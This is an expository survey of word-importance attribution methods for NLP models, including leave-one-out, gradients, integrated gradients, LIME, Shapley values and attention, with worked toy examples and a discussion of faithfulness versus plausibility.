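# Do word-importance methods in NLP identify features humans find meaningful?

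## What word-importance explanations claim

In natural language processing (NLP), an attribution method takes one output of a language model and assigns a number to each part of the input according to how much that part contributed to the output. When the parts are words, the number is a word-importance score. A neural network turns words into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce an answer, and nobody can tell from the arithmetic why it produced that answer. Researchers developed attribution methods to provide a short substitute for the missing explanation. Developers can use word-importance scores to look for errors, and users can use them to decide whether to trust the answer.

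High-scoring words may not be the ones a person would pick. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted the low-scoring words from a question until only "did" remained, and the model kept its answer. How to interpret this result depends on what the scores were supposed to mean.

### Label, confidence and heatmap

A text classifier assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. Given an input x of n words, it computes a probability f(y | x) for every label y, and these probabilities add up to one. It predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of an invented classifier that labels a phrase from a film review, "the year 's best and most unpredictable comedy", as positive with confidence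 0.91.

An attribution method adds one number per word, and a heatmap displays those numbers as shading. For this phrase it might look as follows (the shades here are made up, to show the format):

| the | year | 's | best | and | most | unpredictable | comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | dark | none | light | medium | light |

Most readers will take this to mean that the classifier predicted "positive" mainly because of the word "best", which is roughly the intended reading, with two qualifications.

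A word-importance score always concerns one chosen label. Many methods produce signed scores, where a positive number counts in favour of the label and a negative number against it. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) reports scores for a sentiment classifier, averaged over many short phrases of the same type. In phrases like "not good", which the classifier labelled negative, the negation had an average score of 2.5 for that label and the positive word had −1.4. In phrases like "very good", which it labelled very positive, "very" had 1.1 and "good" had 4.5. The importance of "good" therefore depends on the label being explained, since the word counts against "negative" in the first case and for "very positive" in the second.

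The second qualification is that giving each word its own score suggests that each word contributes separately. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat a heatmap as a claim that the model's decision depended more on some words than on others. They state, without endorsing it, the underlying assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The phrase "not good" fits this assumption poorly, because the effect of "not" depends on the word after it. Feng and colleagues make the same complaint, that a heatmap suggests a weighted sum of words, which few neural networks compute.

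Four tasks recur in the experiments on these methods. In sentiment analysis, a model labels the opinion a text expresses, either as positive or negative or on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The usual texts are film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In textual entailment, the model labels a premise and hypothesis as entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise rules it out, or neutral if the premise leaves it open. The standard dataset is SNLI. In question answering, the model picks out the part of a passage that answers a question, as in the dataset SQuAD. In fact verification, the model judges a claim against a piece of evidence. The best-known dataset is FEVER, where one claim places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the USA and the evidence mentions Los Angeles County. Feng and colleagues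 also use visual question answering, which replaces the passage with an image.

### When the model writes text

A classifier has one output to explain, but a generative language model, the kind behind chatbots, produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a possible label. Any method built for classifiers then works on a single step, and its importance scores refer to the probability of the token the model chose.

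Often people want to know about the whole response. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(response | prompt) = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens)

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) takes this sum as the quantity to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by dividing the probability of the response given the full prompt by its probability without the information from that token, then taking the logarithm. A token that makes the response ten times as probable would score about 2.3 with natural logarithms, and one that makes no difference would score zero.

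The choice between these quantities changes the heatmap. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and the response "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what comes next. If only the prompt can receive scores, the credit goes to "black". Both maps can be correct, but it is a mistake to conclude from the first that the prompt hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. The same mistake is easy to make when explaining a false statement in a summary. The summary's own preceding words get most of the credit, so the source document can seem irrelevant before anyone has asked which of its words led to the error.

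### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can lack faithfulness or plausibility, which are different faults. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output, and so what that output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg took both terms from earlier writers, but they argued at length for distinguishing them in a 2020 paper.

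They illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will believe it and may jail or release the defendant for reasons the model never used. They suggest this may be the worst case of all, which seems right, because an explanation that looked like nonsense would at least put the judge on guard.

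Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the heatmaps that highlight words and distrust the others, and their decisions would improve, even though every heatmap is false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg also want human judgement, which measures plausibility, kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

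A faithful explanation of a model that behaves badly has to show the bad behaviour, so it will look wrong to a sensible reader. Arras and colleagues give the example "it never fails to engage us", which is praise but which their classifier took for criticism. According to the heatmap, the classifier ignored "never"; they suspect that the strong negative effect of "fails" outweighed it. A reader may fairly object that "never" reverses the sentence's meaning, but that error is the classifier's, and the heatmap has located it.

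The same can happen when the model answers correctly, though it is then easier to miss. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a passage gives the Panthers' and the Broncos' practice grounds for the Super Bowl, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The model answered correctly, but "Broncos" had the lowest importance of any word in the question. The scores look absurd, because a reader would need the team's name to choose between the two locations. Feng and colleagues blame the model rather than the method, since the model kept its answer and its high confidence when they removed the name. Highlighting "Broncos" would have made sense to readers but misled them about how the model reached its answer.

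Arras and colleagues point out that an odd-looking heatmap has at least two possible causes: the method may be inaccurate, or the classifier may be making a mistake. The heatmap alone does not show which. Jacovi and Goldberg add that researchers should not score faithfulness against correct labels, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and a correct label only shows what the model should have predicted.

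A faithful explanation can still mislead readers, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue in a later 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They examine models in which a selector picks some words from the text and a predictor sees only those words. People in the field accept such highlights as faithful because the predictor has no other input. But the selector could pass on commas for one label and full stops for another, and the predictor could infer the label from the punctuation. In their invented review, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short," the selector might choose a label because of "Iran" but pass on "disappointed", which readers would accept as a reason. The highlight would show exactly what the predictor saw but give readers a false idea of how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose that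 an explanation should be accurate both about the causes of a decision and about whatever people will naturally infer from it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still separates faithfulness from plausibility. It adds a third criterion, utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone do something, such as decide when to rely on a model.

### Three senses of "meaningful"

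"Plausibility" is a vague term, and "meaningful to humans" is even vaguer. Researchers who ask whether high-scoring words are meaningful have meant at least three things, which require different experiments.

The weakest claim is that someone who inspects the top-ranked words will find the sort that ought to matter. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, ranked words by their importance to three sentiment models and pointed to entries such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful". *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) gives similar examples, with "brilliant" and "funny" highlighted in positive reviews and "cafe" set against "bar" in a pair of contradictory sentences. A more careful approach relies on the judgment of people other than the researchers. Feng and colleagues showed crowd workers an original text and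 two shortened versions, one made by deleting low-scoring words and the other by deleting words at random, and asked which shortened version they preferred.

A stricter sense requires the words a method selects to match the ones people mark as evidence. Annotators read a text with its label and mark the words that justify the label, called their rationale, which a program can then compare with the method's selection. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists the usual measures. Suppose an annotator marks "best" and "unpredictable" in the comedy review, and the method selects "best" and "comedy". They share one of the three distinct words, so the intersection over union is 1/3. Precision, the share of selected words that the annotator also marked, is 1/2. Recall, the share of marked words that the method also selected, is 1/2, and so is the F1 score, which combines the two.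 Sun describes such agreement as a common proxy for plausibility. It is only a proxy because annotators mark what justifies the label to them, without knowing what the model used.

The third sense is whether the words let a person reach the answer. To test this, experimenters hide the rest of the text and give people the same task as the model. Feng and colleagues also did this, showing one group of crowd workers the original inputs and another only the shortened ones. The comparison group matters because someone guessing between two sentiment labels will be right about half the time. In a related test, forward simulation, people see the input and the explanation and predict the model's output. They succeed by matching the model, even where it is wrong.

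Different studies test different senses of "meaningful", and a set of words can pass one test and fail another. "Broncos" looks reasonable, and any annotator would mark it. But the word alone would not be enough for a reader to find the answer, because the passage also names the hotel where the team stayed, and "Broncos" doesn't indicate whether the question is about practice or lodging. "Best" is enough by itself for almost anyone to label the comedy review positive, but its recall would be only 1/3 against an annotator who had marked "best", "most" and "unpredictable".

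## Leave-one-out: scoring a word by deleting it

The most direct way to find out whether a model's output depends on a word is to delete the word and run the model again. Leave-one-out does this for each word in turn. Write x₋ᵢ for the input x without word i, and y for the label the model predicts. Then

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

The invented classifier gave the comedy review's "positive" label a probability of 0.91. If deleting "best" lowered that probability to 0.66, "best" would score 0.25. The score always uses the probability of the original label, even if the classifier would label the shortened text differently. A word's score is positive if deleting it lowers that probability and negative if deleting it raises the probability.

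Leave-one-out takes n extra runs of the model for a sentence of n words. Feng and colleagues call this highly inefficient for long sentences and instead estimate the scores from the gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass. However, leave-one-out needs only the model's output probabilities. Each score is measured directly, with no assumption about what happens inside the model, but is difficult to interpret.

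### Word lists from three sentiment networks

Feng and colleagues write that the words leave-one-out selects closely match human perception, and they cite two papers for this. One is the 2016 paper by Li and colleagues, who used a different formula. They started from the loss, S = −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is zero when P is 1 and grows as P falls. A word's score is the relative change in loss when the word is deleted, averaged over all the test sentences that contain it:

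importance of a word = average of (S without the word − S with the word) / S with the word

Subtracting in this order gives harmful deletions a positive score, which matches the paper's tables. The paper's formula subtracts in the reverse order, which would make those scores negative.

Dividing by the starting loss has a large effect. Suppose that deleting a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.35. The plain difference is 0.64. The loss rises from 0.010 to 1.050, so the relative score is about 103. A fall from 0.70 to 0.06 is also a difference of 0.64, but its relative score is only about 6.9. The formula greatly magnifies deletions from sentences that the network was almost certain about, and a few such sentences can dominate a word's average. This explains how "masterpiece" could score 104 for one of the networks. Five words in the top 20 for all three networks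 had these scores:

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | One-directional LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 104 | 32 | 3.3 |
| sweetest | 47 | 14 | 2.3 |
| dreadful | 44 | 32 | 6.2 |
| pathetic | 17 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| brilliant | 8.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

All three networks read a sentence one word at a time. An LSTM has gates that control how much it retains from earlier words, and the bidirectional version also reads the sentence backwards. "Masterpiece" ranked first for both LSTMs, and "pathetic" ranked first for the plain network. In column order, the networks chose the correct label on the five-step sentiment scale for 52.6, 50.1 and 45.3 percent of sentences. Li and colleagues conclude that the better networks are more sensitive to sentiment words, presumably because of the gates. But part of the difference in scores may come from the formula. A network that is more certain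 to begin with has a smaller starting loss, so the same fall in probability produces a larger score.

A score cannot fall below −1, because deleting a word cannot remove more than the whole loss. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", whose correct label is negative. If the network had given that label a probability of 0.10, deleting "revelatory" would have raised it to 0.79. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", whose correct label is very positive.

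Li and colleagues use such words to diagnose errors and describe four patterns. A sentiment word may refer to something in the plot, such as the "shame" felt by a film's characters. Its usual meaning may be reversed, as with "bonehead". It may be hypothetical or ironic, as in "i should be enjoying this", or it may be a concession, like "revelatory". Some entries fit none of these patterns. "Captivating", for example, scored −0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", where it is plain praise and the correct label is positive. This is likely because the labels use a five-step scale. The network may have predicted "very positive", and deleting the word lowered the prediction to "positive".

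These scores are for the correct label, whereas Feng and colleagues score words for the label the model predicts. When the model is wrong, a word's two scores can have opposite signs. For example, "bonehead" counts against the correct label, "very positive", but if the network classified the sentence as negative, the word counts in favour of its prediction.

The lists are weak evidence about human perception. Li and colleagues asked no outside readers to judge them, and sensible words are easiest to find at the top of a ranking over a whole vocabulary. Further down the bidirectional LSTM's list, "pet" outranks "delight" and "hilarious". Because the scores are averages, they also don't show whether the heatmap for any particular sentence would look reasonable.

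### Redundancy and interaction

A small invented classifier shows how leave-one-out can miss the words that matter most. It adds up a total called the logit, starting from −1. It adds 3 if "great" or "wonderful" is present (once, even if both are) and 0.2 if "film" is present. The probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). For the text "a great wonderful film", deletions have these effects:

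| Deleted | Logit | Probability of "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2.2 | 0.90 | |
| "a" | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "great" | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "wonderful" | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "film" | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "great" and "wonderful" | −0.8 | 0.31 | 0.59 |

A heatmap of the leave-one-out scores would shade only "film", a word that hardly matters. The scores are correct, since deleting either adjective alone doesn't change the classifier's output. But a score of zero doesn't show that the classifier didn't use the word, because each adjective is redundant while the other is present, and leave-one-out never deletes both.

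The problem was known before anyone applied these methods to neural language models. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give the example of "1 OR 1". The answer is still 1 if either value is hidden, so a method that hides one value at a time scores both as unimportant. They argue that a sound explanation has to consider every subset of the features (more than a million for a 20-word sentence), which is the idea behind Shapley values.

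Ordinary reviews often express the same opinion several times, so this kind of redundancy should be common. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting a single word only marginally reduced the accuracy of classifiers built on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Redundancy would produce this result, but so would having many words that don't matter.

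Li and colleagues also tried deleting several words together. They looked for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the predicted label, which in the toy case is "great" and "wonderful". They trained a second model to choose the deletions because checking every combination takes too long. They rewarded this model for changing the label, and the reward shrank as it deleted more words. They ran it on hotel reviews averaging 120 words, with separate ratings for service, location, rooms and value. In the examples they print, the deleted phrases mostly concern the right aspect of the hotel. For one of the two networks, a bidirectional LSTM, the search needed more deletions and sometimes removed passages about other aspects.

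Words can also interact so that leave-one-out counts the same effect twice. Another invented classifier has a logit of 2 if a text contains both "not" and "bad", and −2 otherwise. For "not bad", the probability of "positive" is 0.88, and deleting either word lowers it to 0.12. Each word scores 0.76, for a total of 1.52, but deleting both lowers the probability by only 0.76. The scores can't be read as shares of the classifier's confidence, because they add up to too little when words are redundant and too much when an effect requires several words together.

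A word's score is also valid only for the exact wording around it. Feng and colleagues deleted words one at a time from a question about which company won a free advertisement through a QuickBooks contest. After one deletion, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score in the question. When they then deleted the word with the lowest score, "advertisement" had the lowest score of the words that remained.

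### Deleting, masking or replacing

Ways to remove a word from a sentence include deleting it and closing the gap, or masking it with a placeholder, such as the marker a model uses for unknown words. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) objects that both can leave ungrammatical text. The model's confidence may then fall because the sentence is strange, not because it lost the word's meaning.

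One proposed remedy is to fill the gap with plausible words. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, the source of the "cafe" and "bar" example, uses BERT to suggest replacements. The method runs the classifier on each replacement and averages the outputs, weighting each by the probability BERT assigns to that replacement. The word's score is the difference between the original output and this average.

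Pham and colleagues found a serious flaw in this method: it gives predictable words scores near zero even when the classifier relies on them. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979 when asked to fill the gap left by that word, so the average consists almost entirely of the original sentence. On the scale of plain probabilities, the score for "stepping" could not exceed 0.021 even if the classifier relied on nothing else. When Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's final weights with random ones, which they did three times, the scores for such predictable words stayed near zero.

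Pham and colleagues also looked at why replacement had seemed better than deletion. The usual test removes the highest-scoring words first and tracks the model's confidence; a lower average is better. On sentiment sentences, each method did better when the test removed words the same way the method did. When the test deleted words, leave-one-out by deletion averaged 0.424 and the replacement method 0.473. When the test replaced words with BERT's suggestions, deletion averaged 0.507 and replacement 0.492. On four other measures, they found no evidence that replacement was better, which is a fair reason to prefer plain deletion for single words.

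Deletion, however, compares the text with a shorter one, while replacement compares the word with others that could have stood in its place. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses replacement for generated text, averaging over every token in the vocabulary so that the prompt keeps its length. A negative score then means that other tokens would have made the response more probable. One prompt opened with the heading "Passage", which the model split into "Pass" and "age", and asked when the Cassini probe was launched. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a garbled reply, and "age" had a negative score. The model favoured "entence", the ending of "Sentence", and when the heading was changed to the non-word "Passentence", the reply became coherent. A reader would probably not have picked out "age" as the source of the trouble. The study covers only seven prompts and eight models, all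 with fewer than two billion parameters.

### Long prompts and retrieved passages

Current language models often receive long documents along with a question, and researchers then delete sentences or passages as well as single words. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual formula:

score of a passage = log P(response | all passages, question) − log P(response | all passages except this one, question)

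It then uses the scores to decide where information came from. It sets negative scores to zero and converts the rest into shares of the total. A passage with at least an equal share counts as a source of the response. If its share is smaller, the method attributes the information to what the model learned in training.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) gives reason to doubt that deletion can settle this. It tested whether leave-one-out scores separate claims that originated in a retrieved passage from claims that did not. Across six models, leave-one-out reached an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. ContextCite, which bases its scores on 64 random combinations of deletions per claim, reached 0.507 on a model where leave-one-out reached 0.541, so the extra deletions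 did not help. The paper explains that deletion measures how much a passage adds to a claim's probability, which is different from where the claim came from. Redundancy may also contribute, because a claim stays probable without the passage if the model already learned the same fact in training.

The n extra runs may be less of an obstacle than they were. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents a randomized algorithm that estimates all the leave-one-out scores together, without a separate run for each token. The number of operations grows with the size of the model's computation and the precision required. The algorithm computes exact values only for a few tokens whose estimates vary too much.

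### Words that steer reasoning

Language models now write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) used leave-one-out to find the words that influence these steps, then asked the models about those words. They tested four open-weight models: Qwen-3.5 with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU (exam questions).

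In a finer analysis, they examined one generated word at a time, deleting each earlier word of the chain in turn and comparing the model's probabilities for the next token with and without it. They call an earlier word a pivot word if deleting it changes which token is most probable and the token the model wrote is the most probable one either before or after the deletion. They then showed the same model the problem and the chain, with the pivot word marked, and asked whether deleting it would change the next word.

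In one chain from the 4B Qwen model, the most probable next word after "While they are not a" was "complete", at 14.4 percent. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowered the probability of "complete" to 8.5 percent, and "significant" became the most probable word, at 12.1 percent. When asked about the "and", the model answered that deleting it would change nothing.

The Qwen models gave such answers for 31.3 to 79.7 percent of pivot words, depending on the model and the dataset, and the Gemma models for 10.7 to 46.4 percent. Larger models did not do consistently better than smaller ones from the same family.

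A coarser analysis deletes words from the prompt and measures the change in the whole response. Jiang and colleagues kept every prompt word whose deletion changed the average log-probability per token by at least 0.1 in either direction. A change of 0.1 makes a 100-token response about 22,000 times more or less probable. The models denied that the response depended on 9.1 to 68.0 percent of these words. Denials were mostly rarer for the most influential words. On TruthfulQA, the 27B Gemma model denied the influence of 19.8 percent of the 308 words that met the 0.1 threshold and none of the 24 that reached 0.5.

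Jiang and colleagues' human check bears most directly on whether influential words are meaningful. Three co-authors rated 150 pivot words whose influence was denied in the 4B Qwen model's output, and judged 87 percent of them superfluous to the reasoning step. A word can therefore have a measurable effect on a current model's output and still look irrelevant to a reader. Because the sample included only words whose influence had been denied, the 87 percent is not an estimate for influential words in general. Each co-author labelled a separate 50 words, so their agreement on this sample can't be measured.

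It is less clear that the models are mistaken about anything important. A word can be a pivot word without having a large effect. In the "and" example, the probability of "complete" fell by about six percentage points, and the most likely continuation changed because two continuations had similar probabilities. The change may also leave the meaning of the answer intact. In the analysis of whole responses, the question also pushed the models towards denial by describing common words such as "the" and "and" as almost always filler. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test a neutral version.

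They also tested whether suppressing words improved the answers. In each prompt, they took the most influential word that the model had labeled irrelevant, blocked most of its effect on the response, and had the model answer again. The 4B Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.3 to 81.2 percent. The average gain across five benchmarks was 3.9 percentage points for this model and between 1.1 and 1.5 for the other three. When they suppressed the most influential word regardless of its label, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 44.2 percent. They suspect this word was often a number needed for the calculation. If so, leave-one-out often correctly identified the most important word, and a reader would have chosen it too.

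To suppress the word, Jiang and colleagues left it in place and zeroed the stored values through which later tokens draw on it. Deleting the word would have shifted every later token's position, which can itself change the output. To see how much this shift had affected their deletion scores, they scored the prompt words again by zeroing. On GSM8K, both procedures selected the same word for suppression in 90.3 percent of questions for the 4B Qwen model and 92.0 percent for the 12B Gemma model. They did not repeat the check for pivot words, so the shift in position may explain some of the changed predictions in that experiment, including the one from "complete" to "significant".

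## Gradients, local surrogates and Shapley values

The gradient gives a cheap estimate of almost the same quantity as leave-one-out. A neural network represents word i as a list of numbers, its embedding vᵢ. The gradient of the confidence with respect to vᵢ, written ∇ᵢf, is the rate at which the confidence changes as each of those numbers changes. If that rate stayed constant while the embedding shrank to zero, the total fall would be

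f(x) − f(x with vᵢ set to zero) ≈ ∇ᵢf · vᵢ

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) derives the score as a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curved function with a straight line of the same slope. For a 120-word review, this method takes two passes through the network, while leave-one-out takes 121.

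Feng and colleagues report that this estimate selected the same words for removal as trying every deletion. The two methods may select different words in other models. Setting an embedding to zero leaves a gap in the sentence, which deletion would close. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) also shows that the exact effect of zeroing one feature includes higher-order terms, which the gradient estimate omits.

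### Saturation

The omitted terms can be large when the confidence is nearly flat. Suppose a classifier's logit starts at −2 and the word "superb" adds 8, an amount proportional to the size of its embedding. The logit is then 6 and the confidence 0.998, and deleting the word lowers the confidence by 0.88, to 0.12. But the slope of the confidence at 0.998 is about 0.0025 per unit of logit, so the gradient estimate of the fall is 0.0025 × 8, or 0.02.

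In this case the ranking of the words stays the same, because the flat slope shrinks every word's score by the same factor. Input reduction uses only the ranking, which may be why the approximation worked for Feng and colleagues. Many researchers avoid the problem by taking the gradient of the logit.

Flat regions inside the network are a bigger problem for gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1.

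The invented classifier that added 3 to its logit if "great" or "wonderful" was present can be written as adding 3 × f(x), where x is the number of those adjectives in the text. In "a great wonderful film", x is 2, so the gradient gives both adjectives zero, as leave-one-out did.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input x. For input number i, the integrated gradient is

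IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

At α = 0 the model receives the baseline, at α = 1 the real input, and in between a blend of the two. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. In the toy classifier, the path starts with every word absent and adds them all at the same rate. The two adjectives each raise the logit at a rate of 3 until both are half present, then stop raising it. Each therefore scores 3 × ½ = 1.5, and "film" scores 0.2. The scores add up to 3.2, the difference between the logit for the text (2.2) and for the baseline (−1). This property, called completeness, holds for any differentiable model.

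Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5 percent of the true difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

The scores depend on the baseline. If the toy calculation starts from a text that already contains "great", both adjectives score zero, "great" because it doesn't change and "wonderful" because it adds nothing to "great". A black picture is a natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious counterpart. Sundararajan and colleagues set all embeddings to zero, which doesn't correspond to any actual sentence. They justify this by saying that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

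Sundararajan and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. Most of the high-scoring words were ones a person would choose, such as "how many" for a number. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ?", the name "charles" counted towards predicting a yes/no answer. They think the network had learned an undesirable correlation and the heatmap correctly showed it.

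### LIME and Shapley values

Gradients require access to the inside of the model. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, needs only its outputs. It makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Write zᵢ = 1 if word i is still in a copy and 0 if not. LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

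Σ π(z) × [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]²

where the sum runs over the copies and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The weight wᵢ is the score of word i. ContextCite, the method with 64 random combinations of deletions per claim, works on the same principle.

The scores depend heavily on the choice of π. Suppose we fit the toy classifier's logit on every possible copy of "a great wonderful film". If all copies have equal weight, each adjective scores 1.5. If each deleted word divides a copy's weight by ten, each adjective scores only 0.27, because the copies that lack both adjectives hardly count. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly object that LIME may never sample far enough from the input to leave a flat region.

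Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the words in the set S are present. The score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over every set S of the other words. The fraction looks forbidding but has a simple meaning. Add the words to an empty text one at a time, note how much the output changes when word i arrives, and average over all possible orders. In the toy classifier, "great" adds 3 if it arrives before "wonderful" and nothing if it arrives after. Each happens in half the orders, so "great" scores 1.5, as does "wonderful". "Film" always adds 0.2.

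Shapley values are complete too, so they avoid the double counting that leave-one-out produced for "not bad". Leave-one-out gives each word 4 on that classifier's logit, while Shapley values give each word 2.

The cost is the number of subsets, which doubles with every added word. SHAP, a family of methods by Lundberg and Lee, and its relatives therefore rely on approximations such as sampling. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that many of the partial inputs are unlike anything the model met in training and may distort the scores. On the toy logit, the methods give these results:

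| Method | "great" | "wonderful" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| LIME, weight divided by ten per deletion | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, all words absent at baseline | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

### Attention weights

Some networks use an attention mechanism, which represents a text as a weighted average over its words, with positive weights that add up to one. Researchers took large weights as a sign of important words, which requires no extra computation because the network already produces the weights.

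Jain and Wallace challenged this in 2019, finding that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other importance measures and that quite different weights could produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* summarizes the debate by saying that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one counts as an explanation and how one tests it. Attention fails if an explanation must be the only set of weights compatible with the prediction, but it can more easily meet the weaker requirement of being one workable account of the prediction.

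Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised a simpler problem, which is that attention weights in an LSTM don't capture a word's influence on the output through the network's memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) still lists doubts about faithfulness as a reason not to rely on attention.

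### Disagreement on the same input

In the toy table, all the methods agree about "film", which acts independently of the other words, but they disagree about the adjectives, whose effects overlap. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) gives a general explanation by rewriting fourteen methods, including gradient times input and single-feature deletion, as different rules for allocating the effects a feature has by itself and those it has in combination with others.

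Two complete methods can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with both inputs at 0 in the baseline and at 1 and 3 in the actual input. Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller input at every point between the baseline and the actual input. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output rises only when the second input is switched from its baseline value, and each input is second in half of the possible orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective", and they are right, since the function itself does not determine how to divide a joint effect.

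Such differences appear in recent language models as well as in toy functions. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz inserted copies of the sentence "Unrelated sentence." into maths word problems and applied five methods to the results. They scored each method by coverage, the fraction of the original problem's sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit.

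Two of the methods blanked out the same sentences and differed only in how they measured the effect. On Llama 3 8B, the fall in the log-probability of the response gave a coverage of 0.262, while the shift in the whole distribution over next tokens gave 0.441. Integrated gradients did worse than either on this model, at 0.160, but reached 0.582 on Qwen 3 8B, where the log-probability method had 0.230. Multiplying integrated gradients by attention weights lowered coverage on all four models tested. (The gradient figures come from 250 problems and the others from 500.)

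Coverage is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because it assumes that a model uses the sentences a person would need. Walker and Ewetz also ran deletion tests, removing the highest-scoring sentences first. In seven of the eight main comparisons on one of their two measures, the log-probability method was better than integrated gradients at finding influential sentences. This result may overstate the method's advantage, because Pham and colleagues found that a test tends to favour whichever method removes text in the same way as the test.

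### A limit on complete and linear methods

The scores of integrated gradients and Shapley values always add up, but they don't necessarily show what the model would do if a word changed. Three variants of the toy classifier illustrate this. Each starts from a logit of −1 and has a logit of 2 when both adjectives are present.

| What the classifier adds | Shapley score of "great" | Fall in logit if "great" is deleted |
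|---|---|---|
| 3 if either adjective is present | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 for each adjective | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 only if both are present | 1.5 | 3 |

Someone who sees only the score of 1.5 can't tell which classifier produced it, and so can't predict the effect of the deletion.

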